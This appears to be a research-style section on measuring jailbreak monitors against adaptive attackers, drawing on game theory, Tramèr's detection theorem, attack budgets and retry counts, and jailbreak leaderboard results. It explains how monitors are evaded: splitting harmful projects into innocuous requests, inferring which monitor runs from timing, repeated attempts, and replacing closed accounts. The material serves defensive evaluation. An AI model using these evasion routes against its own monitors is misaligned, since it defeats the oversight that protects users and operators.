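However, *V* has to be measured on what the monitor sees, and the harmful act may be outside its view. A worried parent and a poisoner may use the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the poisoning happens later, offline. *V* can then be close to zero for the monitor although the outcomes are completely different. Splitting a harmful project into requests that ordinary users also make has a similar effect, unless the monitor can put the pieces together. More information, such as the rest of the conversation or the effects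 of an agent's actions, cannot lower *V* and may raise the ceiling, which a better model reading the same text cannot do.

### Detection and classification are about equally hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Many developers have hoped that a classifier that can't label such inputs correctly could at least detect them and refuse to answer.

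Suppose a classifier with a detector is robust up to distance *ε*. This means that it labels the original image correctly and, for any altered version within *ε*, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust up to *ε*/2:

1. Run the original system on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within *ε*/2 of the altered one for any that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

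The search always succeeds, because the unaltered original is within *ε*/2 of the altered image and the system accepts it. Any image that the search finds is also within *ε*/2 of the altered image, so it is within *ε* of the original, where the system never accepts an image with a wrong label. The new classifier therefore has the same robust accuracy as the old system, but at distance *ε*/2 instead of *ε*. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

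The search in step 2 would take far too long on a real network for the classifier to be practical, but Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. One detector for small photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. If that were true, a slow classifier would exist with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier far more robust than the best known at the time, yet none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. More likely, the developers had not found the strongest attacks, and other researchers have since broken many of these detectors.

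This check needs no new attack, only published error rates. The robust accuracy that a paper implicitly claims is at least

1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate − ordinary error rate

One of the 14 detectors had a false-alarm rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% under its developers' own adaptive attack and an ordinary error rate of 5%. These rates imply a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 4. The best classifier known to Tramèr had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that distance. He had to leave out papers that reported only a single AUROC, because it doesn't imply a useful limit.

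The argument has a loophole if a slow classifier can do what fast ones can't. Tramèr doubts this, since the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. Proven results also fit the theorem closely. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% under attack for pixel changes of up to 4/255, and the best comparable detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

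A jailbreak monitor already sorts items into two classes, so the theorem applies most directly when developers add a second detector for tampered inputs. The proof holds for edit distance, so if developers say that the pair withstands any 100 word edits, they imply that a slow monitor exists that withstands any 50 without ever rejecting an input as tampered. By comparison, the spam certificates cover 6 to 12 edits, though proofs usually understate robustness. This check doesn't work for attackers who can reword text freely, because the proof needs a true measure of distance, in which the direct distance between two inputs is never more than the distance through a third. Tramèr notes that even the usual measure for stickers placed on images fails this condition, and no agreed measure exists for similarity of meaning.

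## How good is a monitor when attacker and defender each respond to the other?

A worst-case detection rate describes how one fixed monitor performs against the best attack on it. But the defender can respond too, for instance by switching between monitors at random so that attackers don't know which one will check the next item. The *game value* is the result a defender can guarantee when attacker and defender each choose the best response to the other.

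### Two monitors and two types of attack

Suppose an operator has two monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and can run only one of them on each item. Attackers can use two types of attack.

| Policy | Detects type 1 | Detects type 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always monitor A | 95% | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Always monitor B | 40% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| A for a random 30% of items, B for the rest | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

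The average favours A and the worst case favours B, but the random mix guarantees more than either.

In game theory, a *payoff* is what a player gets from an outcome. Here the defender's payoff is the detection rate and the attacker's is its negative. One side's gain is always the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side does. If the defender always runs A, the attacker's best response is type 2. The best response to type 2 is B, the best response to B is type 1, and the best response to type 1 is A again. These responses form a cycle, so no fixed pair of choices is stable.

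Choosing at random with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. If the operator runs A with probability *p*, the detection rates are

type 1: 0.95*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*)

type 2: 0.25*p* + 0.70(1 − *p*)

The rates for type 1 and type 2 are equal when *p* = 0.30. A higher *p* lowers the rate for type 2 and a lower *p* lowers the rate for type 1, and the attacker would switch to whichever type had become easier.

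The attacker can also mix, using type 1 for 45% of attacks. Each monitor then catches 56.5% of attacks, so the operator cannot do better, whichever it uses. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, and the value of the game is 56.5%.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution for any game with two choices on each side and circular best responses. If A catches the two types at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, and B at *b*₁ and *b*₂, then

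share of items for A = (*b*₂ − *b*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *b*₂ − *b*₁)

game value = (*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂ + *b*₂ − *b*₁)

The value describes the whole set of monitors, so a new monitor should be judged by how much it raises that value. A monitor that caught 50% of each type would have a better worst case than A or B, but it would add nothing here. The attacker's 45% mix already limits the defender to 56.5%, and the new monitor would catch only 50% of that mix.

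### Announcing the policy but hiding the draw

In *Stackelberg play*, one side commits to a strategy and announces it, and the other side then chooses its best response. Announcing the 30% mix doesn't help the attacker, because both types of attack face the same detection rate. The policy therefore satisfies Kerckhoffs's rule that a defender shouldn't rely on a secret design.

The individual draws have to stay secret. If attackers see which monitor is running before they choose, they will use type 2 against A and type 1 against B. The detection rate then falls to 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 40% = 35.5%, and the operator would do better always running B. Attackers might learn the draw just from a difference in response time. If they see it for a share *s* of their attacks, the guarantee is 56.5% − 21%·*s*, so mixing is better than always running B unless they see more than about 79% of the draws.

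The analysis applies even if attackers don't read the announcement. Haghtalab and colleagues also prove that a leader who plays repeatedly against a follower with only calibrated forecasts of the leader's actions can, in the long run, average as much as by announcing the best strategy. The leader doesn't need to know the follower's payoffs at the start.

A game value is also an average over the random draws, which may not be enough if one missed attack would be a disaster. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending language model against each other, criticizes an earlier game for guaranteeing safe responses only on average at equilibrium, so individual responses could still be unsafe. The 56.5% also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker who can retry gets a new draw each time.

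Researchers disagree about whether randomising makes classifiers more robust. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* describes a 2020 result by Pinot and colleagues that a randomised classifier can outperform any deterministic one. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* calls the findings conflicting, and proves that for every randomised classifier with two possible answers, some deterministic one does at least as well. To build that deterministic classifier, an operator must calculate how often the randomised one would answer "attack", which in the example would require running both monitors on every item. An operator able to run both might instead raise an alarm whenever either monitor did. If their errors were independent, this would catch 97% of type 1 and 77.5% of type 2, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

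### Weighing attacks by harm

A detection rate counts every missed attack equally. Suppose a successful attack of type 1 does 10 units of harm and one of type 2 does 4. The expected undetected harm of an attack is its harm multiplied by the chance that the monitor misses it.

| Policy | Type 1 | Type 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Always B | 6.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| A for 30% of items | 4.35 | 1.74 | 4.35 |
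| A for 66% of items | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A is now better than B in the worst case. The mix with the best guaranteed detection rate allows more harm than always running A, and the mix with the least harm guarantees only about 40% detection. Before calculating the game value, an operator therefore has to decide whether to limit missed attacks or harm.

### Why the defender randomises

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) starts with a defender who may use any classifier. A share *π* of users are attackers. Benign users produce item *v* with a fixed frequency *P*(*v*) that both sides know. An attacker who sends *v* gains a reward *R*(*v*), but loses *C* if the item raises an alarm. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, plus *F* for every false alarm.

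False alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker, so the game isn't zero-sum. But the attacker can't influence false alarms in this model, so the best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game. The defender gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium.

In most versions of the game, both sides have to be unpredictable, because attackers would usually find an item that gets past a classifier that never changed, and the defender would always flag an item that attackers sent every time.

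The defender could choose from an enormous number of classifiers, 2^*N* for *N* possible items, but needs only *N* + 1 of them:

1. Payoffs depend on the classifiers only through *d*(*v*), the probability that item *v* raises an alarm.
2. Attackers use several different items only if all of them pay equally well, so *R*(*v*) − *C*·*d*(*v*) must be the same for each. More rewarding items must therefore raise an alarm more often.
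3. The defender can produce any such pattern by flagging items whose reward exceeds a threshold and drawing that threshold at random.

This threshold applies to what the attacker would gain, whereas most monitors apply one to a score for how suspicious an item looks. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that a standard classifier whose boundary has a fixed shape will be suboptimal if the attacker's reward doesn't have that shape.

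### Why attackers imitate benign users

Let *q*(*v*) be the share of attacks that use item *v*. The defender will flag *v* only some of the time if flagging it exactly breaks even, which means

*π* · *q*(*v*) · *C* = (1 − *π*) · *P*(*v*) · *F*

If attackers used *v* more often than this, the defender would always flag it, and if they used it less often, the defender would never flag it. So attackers send each of these items in proportion to how often benign users do (*q*(*v*) ∝ *P*(*v*)). They imitate only the rewarding part of benign behaviour, because other items gain them too little.

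One of the paper's numerical examples shows how misleading a detection rate can be in equilibrium. An attacker can access a target up to 100 times and gains 1 each time. Benign users access it 20 times on average. A fifth of users are attackers, who lose 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. According to the paper's formulas, attackers access the target at least 23 times. The defender sets the alarm threshold at random, choosing each whole number from 24 to 100 with probability 1/120, and raises no alarms the remaining 36% of the time.

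The average number of malicious accesses is then about 25, compared with 100 without a monitor. The detection rate is only about 2%, because most attackers stay close to 23. The monitor prevents three quarters of the harm by making large attacks unprofitable, but it would look almost useless if we counted only detected attacks.

Dritsoula and colleagues also tested giving the defender a second source of information, the share of a user's connections that fail. The defender's payoff rose while attackers didn't know about the change. Once attackers learned of it and both sides had adjusted, most of the improvement disappeared, though the defender was still better off than before. A developer who measures the benefit of a new feature before attackers respond will probably overestimate that benefit.

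### Attacks that a monitor can block

In this model, attackers keep their reward even when the defender catches them. Dritsoula and colleagues think this assumption fits fake news and malicious apps, which do some of their damage before anyone removes them. They say it doesn't fit a spam filter that stops a message before anyone reads it. A monitor that blocks an AI agent's action before it happens is more like the spam filter.

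Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow separate payoffs for detected and undetected attacks, and both may depend on the item. The defender still needs only random thresholds, now on a function with a few adjustable numbers. In the simplest case, a blocked attack gains nothing and costs the attacker nothing. To keep expected harm below a limit *G*, the defender must then catch an attack that would do harm *h* with a probability of at least

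1 − *G*/*h*

When *G* is about 2.4, this requires detecting 76% of attacks that do harm of 10 and 40% of attacks that do harm of 4. The 66% mix achieves these rates in the two-monitor example. Attacks that do less harm than *G* need no monitoring.

To use such a rule, the defender has to judge from the item itself how much an attacker could gain. That seems feasible for bank transfers, where the amount is visible, but harder for requests like the earlier question about household chemicals.

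### Random thresholds on real ROC curves

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) considers a single detector and its ROC curve. The defender chooses a threshold. The attacker also picks a threshold and uses the strongest attack that would get past it. The attack succeeds if the defender's threshold is no stricter than the one the attacker picked.

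One study calculated equilibria for ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector, using costs chosen for the analysis. Across 34 curves, a defender who committed to randomizing the threshold had costs 5% to 20% lower than with the best fixed threshold, and 15% lower on average. When both sides chose at the same time, the average reduction was 9%. The defender gained more by announcing the policy because attackers then settled on weaker attacks. For a detector of password guessing, the defender used a lenient threshold 54% of the time, but stricter ones often enough that attackers cut their guessing rate by more than half.

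An operator who chooses at random between thresholds can't read the resulting detection rate off the original ROC curve if attackers are strategic. On a fixed set of attacks, choosing at random between two thresholds gives a detection rate on the straight line between their two points on the curve. Researchers often use this to smooth over a dip in the curve. Lisý and colleagues point out that this fails against strategic attackers, who will tailor their attacks to one of the two thresholds and not to the point in between.

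### Games with a fixed false-alarm rate

An operator who doesn't want to decide how harmful a false alarm is can limit the false-alarm rate instead. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes how *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) splits the problem in two. The inspector first fixes a false-alarm rate and considers only tests with exactly that rate. The inspector and violator then play a zero-sum game over the detection rate, in which the inspector chooses a test and the violator chooses how to cheat. The wider game determines the best false-alarm rate and how often the violator cheats.

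The value of the inner game corresponds to "detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate" when the attacker adapts. Calculating it at each false-alarm rate gives a curve. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) call theirs an equilibrium ROC curve in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*.

Hu and colleagues first consider a detector that ignores the possibility of adaptation. The attacker can change how often malicious messages of each kind occur, at a cost that grows with the difference from their original frequencies. A number *λ* sets how expensive this is. In equilibrium the attacker leaves benign messages alone, and the odds of detection fall by a fixed factor:

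odds after adaptation = odds before × e^(−1/*λ*)

If the detector originally caught 90% of attacks, it catches 77% when *λ* is 1, but only 14% when *λ* is 0.25. When the attacker can make changes without penalty, it catches none.

A detector that expects adaptation does better than this, though still worse than if nobody adapted. The two detectors aren't quite comparable, because the one that expects adaptation follows a different rule. It raises an alarm only when the probability that the message is benign is below a set limit. This limits the share of alarms that are false, not the share of benign messages that set off an alarm (the false-alarm rate). When attackers can change their messages without penalty and attacks are rare, this detector too can end up never raising an alarm.

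*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) lets the attacker alter benign items as well as attacks, within a limit on distortion. The defender must keep false alarms below a limit even under the worst such changes, and the payoff is the share of attacks missed. For detectors that use only how often each symbol occurs in a sequence, the paper proves that, as sequences become very long, one attack strategy is best whatever the defender does.

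If testers had such an attack for a real monitor, they could measure the worst case directly, with no search gap. But nobody has a comparable result for monitors that classify text by its meaning. Tondi and colleagues also show that when the permitted distortion is large enough to make the two sources look alike, no detector of this kind can make both error probabilities shrink exponentially as the sequences get longer.

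### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied similar problems since the 1960s, when the US government commissioned work on how to verify arms control agreements. In *inspection games*, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying the rules. The inspector mainly wants to deter violations, so catching many violators can be a sign that deterrence is failing.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on public transport as a simple example. A passenger who pays loses the fare, and one who doesn't risks a fine. The two are equally attractive when

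share of passengers checked = fare / fine

With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, the inspectors should check 5% of passengers. The transport company is indifferent about checking when the share of passengers who don't pay equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, which is 2.5% if a check costs €1.50. Raising the fare would increase the number of checks but leave the share of fare dodgers the same. That share therefore depends on the cost of a check and doesn't directly measure how good the inspections are.

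In this equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus cites a 1997 newspaper report that Munich's inspectors recovered only about half their costs, although the city checked roughly the share of passengers the formula gives. One likely reason is that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before a check, much as an attacker might see which monitor is running.

For treaty violations, Avenhaus compares the gain *g* from an undetected violation with the penalty *b* for a detected one. Without false alarms, a violation doesn't pay if

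detection rate > *g* / (*g* + *b*)

In the two-monitor example, a guaranteed detection rate of 56.5% deters anyone whose gain is less than 1.3 times the penalty, while always running B deters only those whose gain is less than two thirds of the penalty. If the penalty for a jailbreak is losing an account the attacker can replace for free, *b* is close to zero and no realistic detection rate will deter anyone.

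False alarms weaken deterrence because they also penalize innocent parties. If a false alarm imposes a loss *f* on an innocent party and happens with probability *a*, the required detection rate rises to (*g* + *f*·*a*)/(*g* + *b*). When the inspector and the inspected party choose at the same time, some violations always remain. If the inspector can announce a false-alarm rate and credibly stick to it, the best choice is the lowest rate at which violating no longer benefits the inspected party, who then obeys the rules. Operators can therefore calculate the false-alarm rate from the game, whereas they usually have to pick it by judgement.

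Von Stengel studies an inspector who can make fewer inspections than there are opportunities for a violation. Suppose an AI agent takes two risky steps, the operator can check only one, and the attacker can see whether the first was checked. The attacker gains 1 by succeeding and loses 1 if caught. If the operator chooses the step by coin toss, the attacker can wait and attack the second step only if the first was checked. This succeeds half the time and carries no risk, so the attacker's expected gain is 1/2. The operator's best policy is to check the first step a third of the time, which lowers that gain to 1/3.

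### How wrong can the payoffs be?

Most of the numbers in these games are estimates, because nobody knows exactly how much harm an attack would do or what an attacker wants. But the guarantee in the two-monitor example depends only on the defender's payoffs. The 30% mix catches 56.5% of attacks whatever the attacker wants, and the 66% mix limits expected harm to 2.4 if the harm estimates are right.

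If each of the four detection rates is off by at most 5 percentage points, the game value is also off by at most 5 points. But the errors can easily be larger, since 35 detections in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 56% to 81%.

Harm estimates are usually much less certain. Suppose the harm from type 1 could be anything from 5 to 20, while the harm from type 2 stays at 4.

| Harm from type 1 | Best share of items for A | Worst harm with that share | Worst harm with A for 66% | Worst harm with A for 84% |
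|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 66% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 84% | 2.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

An operator who ran A on 66% of items could suffer twice the expected harm if the estimate of 10 was too low by half. Running A on 84% of items keeps the worst case at 2.7 over the whole range, and adds only 0.3 to the expected harm if the original estimate was right. A report is therefore much more useful if it gives the value for a range of plausible harms instead of a single number.

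Some researchers have built this uncertainty into the game. Roussillon and Loiseau assume several types of attacker with different payoffs, and the defender knows only how likely each type is. The resulting strategy is chosen for its average performance across these types, so a rare type could still do much more damage than average. *Safety Game* (2025) chooses between a language model's possible answers using a game with a fixed budget for extra risk, and treats its risk scores as noisy measurements. *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015) uses machine learning to infer attackers' preferences, then separately chooses randomised decisions within the operator's practical limits. Data on past attacks can mislead this kind of inference, because attackers chose those attacks in response to earlier monitors.

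### Are real attackers this clever?

Dritsoula and colleagues criticise earlier work as too pessimistic for assuming that attackers want exactly the opposite of what the defender wants. The criticism has some merit. If the operator in the example knew that attackers only wanted to use type 1, always running A would catch 95% of attacks, compared with 56.5% for the mix. But the operator would need to be sure of this, because always running A catches only 25% of attacks if attackers are willing to use type 2.

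Real attackers also don't calculate equilibria, and many just run a script. Dritsoula and colleagues reply that the defender's equilibrium strategy limits the damage however the attacker behaves. In the example, a careless attacker who split attempts evenly between the two types would still face a 56.5% detection rate. A alone would catch 60% of those attacks, so the operator gives up a little detection for this protection. Dritsoula and colleagues suggest picking out attackers who follow a predictable pattern, then using the equilibrium strategy against the rest. Lisý and colleagues model equal numbers of attackers who ignore the threshold and attackers who respond to it.

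### Attacks missing from the table

The most serious weakness of a game value is that it covers only the attacks someone has listed. Suppose attackers discover a third type, which A catches 20% of the time and B 10%. The 30% mix now guarantees only 13%. The operator does best by running A all the time, for a game value of 20%, down from the 56.5% correctly calculated for the first two types.

A value calculated from known attacks is therefore an upper bound on what these monitors can guarantee, for the same reason that a measured worst-case detection rate is. Omitting a monitor can make the value too low, because an extra option for the defender can only raise it or leave it unchanged. If the lists of attacks and monitors are both incomplete, the calculated value could be too high or too low.

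The value is a guarantee only if each detection rate in the table is a proven minimum for a whole class of attacks, and the classes together cover everything the threat model allows. If certificates showed that A catches at least 80% of type 1 attacks and 15% of type 2, and B at least 30% and 60%, the same formula would give a guaranteed detection rate of 45.8%, with A running about 32% of the time. Nobody yet has certificates for such a table for jailbreaks in freely worded text.

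## How should the attacker's effort and repeated attempts be counted?

A detection rate usually measures one attempt with an attack that already exists. Real attackers have to find the attack first, and they can often try again when it fails. If every monitor eventually fails against some attacker, operators also need to know how much time or money it takes to defeat theirs.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading AI systems, has found a *universal jailbreak* (a method that works across a range of harmful requests) for every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). This result is for whole systems, in which a monitor may be only one of several safeguards.

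A *budget curve* plots the detection rate against what the attacker can spend. For a budget *b*,

*L*(*b*) = lowest detection rate of any allowed attack that costs at most *b* to find and use

The detection curve can only fall or stay level as the attacker's budget *b* grows. A static test set roughly gives its starting point, and the worst-case detection rate is its value at the largest budget in the threat model. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, so their results belong near the high-budget end. At every budget, testing gives only an upper bound on the detection rate, because someone else may know an attack that needs a smaller budget.

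Biggio and colleagues plotted an early version of this curve in the spam-filter test described earlier, measuring the attacker's budget as the number of words it could change. One of their eight filters clearly did best at every budget until all eight scored zero. This difference had not appeared in their scores on unaltered mail.

Budget curves can also cross. Biggio and colleagues tested two settings of a network intrusion detector against an attacker who could add samples to its training data. One setting was slightly better without an attack, but fell behind once the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The other hardly changed until that share passed 30%. A developer therefore has to decide which budgets are realistic before choosing a setting.

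### Twenty attempts at a 95% detection rate

The simplest budget is a number of attempts. Suppose a monitor catches each attack with probability *d*, failed attempts cost nothing and the results are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − *d*^*n*

At 95% detection, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of evading the monitor at least once. Reducing that chance to 1% requires 99.95% detection.

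| Detection rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

As a rule of thumb, the miss rate per attempt has to be below the acceptable risk divided by the number of attempts. If an attacker can try 1,000 times without penalty, the monitor can miss only about one attack in 100,000 to keep the overall risk at 1%.

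Attempts are rarely independent. If the monitor always misses the same 5% of requests and always catches the rest, repeating a request doesn't help the attacker, whose chance of success stays at 5%. In a milder case, half of all requests have a 10% chance of getting through on each attempt, and the other half are always caught. The average detection rate is still 95%, but if the attacker tries a request 20 times, at least one attempt gets through 44% of the time.

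Correlation of this kind always helps the defender, provided the attacker keeps repeating the same request. The formula underestimates the success rate of an attacker who learns from failures. If the chance of getting through starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the attacker has a 96% chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts.

### When an alarm ends access

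If the operator closes an account at its first alarm, an attacker who needs one success has a 5% chance per account. Correlation between attempts doesn't change this figure, because a failed attempt closes the account.

An attacker can regain retries by opening new accounts. Twenty accounts with one attempt each again give a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, and an attacker needs 20 accounts on average for one success. If an account costs $10 to replace, a successful attack costs about $200 on average. An operator who can link accounts, for example through payment details, raises that cost, perhaps by more than a better monitor would.

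Closing accounts also affects innocent users. In the table, we assume a 95% detection rate, a 1% false-alarm rate, independent results and an innocent user who sends 100 items.

| Account closes at | Attacker gets at least one attack through | Innocent user loses the account |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 5% | 63% |
| Second alarm | 10% | 26% |
| Third alarm | 14% | 8% |
| Fifth alarm | 23% | 0.3% |

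At this false-alarm rate, few operators could close accounts at the first alarm without a person checking it. An evaluation that assumes automatic closure should report how many innocent users would lose their accounts alongside the 5%.

The rule protects best against an attacker who needs many successes from one account. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting two attacks through before the first alarm is 0.25%. A universal jailbreak largely removes this protection, because a method that gets through once will probably get through again.

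### Hours of expert time

Expert time is a broader measure of effort because it includes the work of finding a method. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for the other.

The two times cover different kinds of work. On the weaker system, the experts found and applied a weakness that was already public, so their time doesn't include the original research. On the stronger one, they had to develop a new method. Anyone who later obtained that method might also need only minutes.

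The UK government's December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is too broad, because the comparison covered two systems on one category of request. The Institute says progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still fell to simple, widely available jailbreaks, and the same system could be much easier to break on requests outside biology. Reports of a time to failure therefore need to state the category of request.

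Results for newer systems need the same detail. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version of them.

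For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years. This total doesn't show how many hours were needed to find a jailbreak. To put the search on a budget curve, a reader needs to know when it found each jailbreak and whether it was still finding new ones in the later hours.

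### What a bounty measures

Some developers pay outsiders who report a jailbreak. The reward can go unclaimed even if an attack would cost less than the reward, because outsiders also consider their chance of winning. Someone whose time is worth $100 an hour and who expects a 10% chance of a $10,000 prize should stop after ten hours. If nobody claims the prize, the attack might still take only 20 hours, or $2,000 worth of time.

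A claimed reward can mislead in the other direction, because some people attack systems for fun or reputation. In the contest held by Nasr and colleagues, prizes averaged at most $40 per participant, and the participants' time was probably worth far more. A developer who reports a bounty should therefore give the number of participants, their skill and the hours they spent, as well as the payout.

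### A minimum standard with a price

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) express the attacker's effort in dollars. Their research nonprofit, FAR.AI, also publishes a minimum standard, under which models should withstand known, readily available jailbreaks in a few dangerous fields. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use.

A July 2026 test ran 1,500 attacks against four leading models. Of these, 1,000 were assembled at random from 67 known techniques, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

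| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

These averages divide the money spent by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also model an attacker who works through the random attacks until one succeeds:

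cost ≈ price per query × queries per candidate × candidates per success × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then tests the survivors on 103 requests, including the first eight. If 10% survive, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 queries, which would cost $87.50 at ten cents each, before the correction.

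The correction raises the attacker's estimated effort when the successful attacks are all variants of one idea. This is debatable, because an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool finds a working attack just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop many variants with one repair.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on such choices. For cyberattacks on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24. The model of a careful attacker gives $206, and a version without the quick check gives $954. The AI models ranked in the same order under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

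Scoring errors probably make the models look somewhat harder to jailbreak than they are. Compared with human labels, the automated judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held throughout, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

More importantly, this version of the standard leaves out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. It is a static test that also reports cost. If a model fails, the cost of the successful attack is an upper bound on what an attacker with the same tools needs to spend. Passing shows only that the model resisted this collection of attacks, which FAR.AI acknowledges by calling the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

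### Tests that stop before anything breaks

If a team attacks a monitor for 40 hours without success and then stops, the monitor's time to failure is known only to be more than 40 hours. Statisticians call such a measurement *right-censored*. The same thing happens in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end of the study.

Suppose five equally skilled teams test a monitor. Three break it after 3, 10 and 20 hours, and the other two give up after 40. Averaging only the successes gives 11 hours, which is too low because it leaves out the teams that had most trouble. Counting the other two as successes at 40 hours gives 22.6, which is still too low. If the chance of success per hour is constant, the best estimate is the total time divided by the number of successes:

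(3 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 40) / 3 ≈ 38 hours

The median does not depend on any such assumption. Three of the five teams had succeeded by hour 20, so the median is 20 hours whatever would have happened after hour 40.

If nobody succeeds in *H* total hours, the rule of three gives an average time to failure of at least about *H*/3 with 95% confidence, again assuming a constant chance of success per hour. For example, 300 hours without a success support an average of at least about 100 hours for teams of this kind. They are much weaker evidence about a more skilled team, or about one that would spend its first 300 hours building a tool.

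Timm and colleagues use the same rule for the models they couldn't break. They calculate the cost as if about three of the attacks had worked, which gives roughly $14,200. They write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker would need to spend at least that much to find it.

This wording is a little too strong, because the $14,200 is an average over many searches and some attackers will succeed after spending less. If the average were exactly $14,200, someone who spent $1,000 would have about a 7% chance of success. The limit also applies only to random searches with FAR.AI's techniques.

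Censored results can't rank the systems that the attack didn't break. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro get the same "over $14,200" for biological weapons as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol because the random search found nothing on any of the four, but their true costs could be very different.

We may learn little about other attackers from a censored result. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either set of attacks, although the UK AI Security Institute had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, but the Institute's experts were also free to devise their own method.

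### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A small test can sometimes predict how often a model would fail in a larger one. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and comply once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability of compliance for each request in a small test, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to a larger test.

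Suppose the most effective of 100 requests succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴, and the most effective of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. In their method, each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by the same proportion, here a quarter:

| Number of requests | Exponent | Success probability of the most effective request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
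| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |

A developer who had sent each of the 1,000 requests once would probably have seen no failures. According to the forecast, however, someone who sends 100,000 requests may come across one that works one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most effective few.

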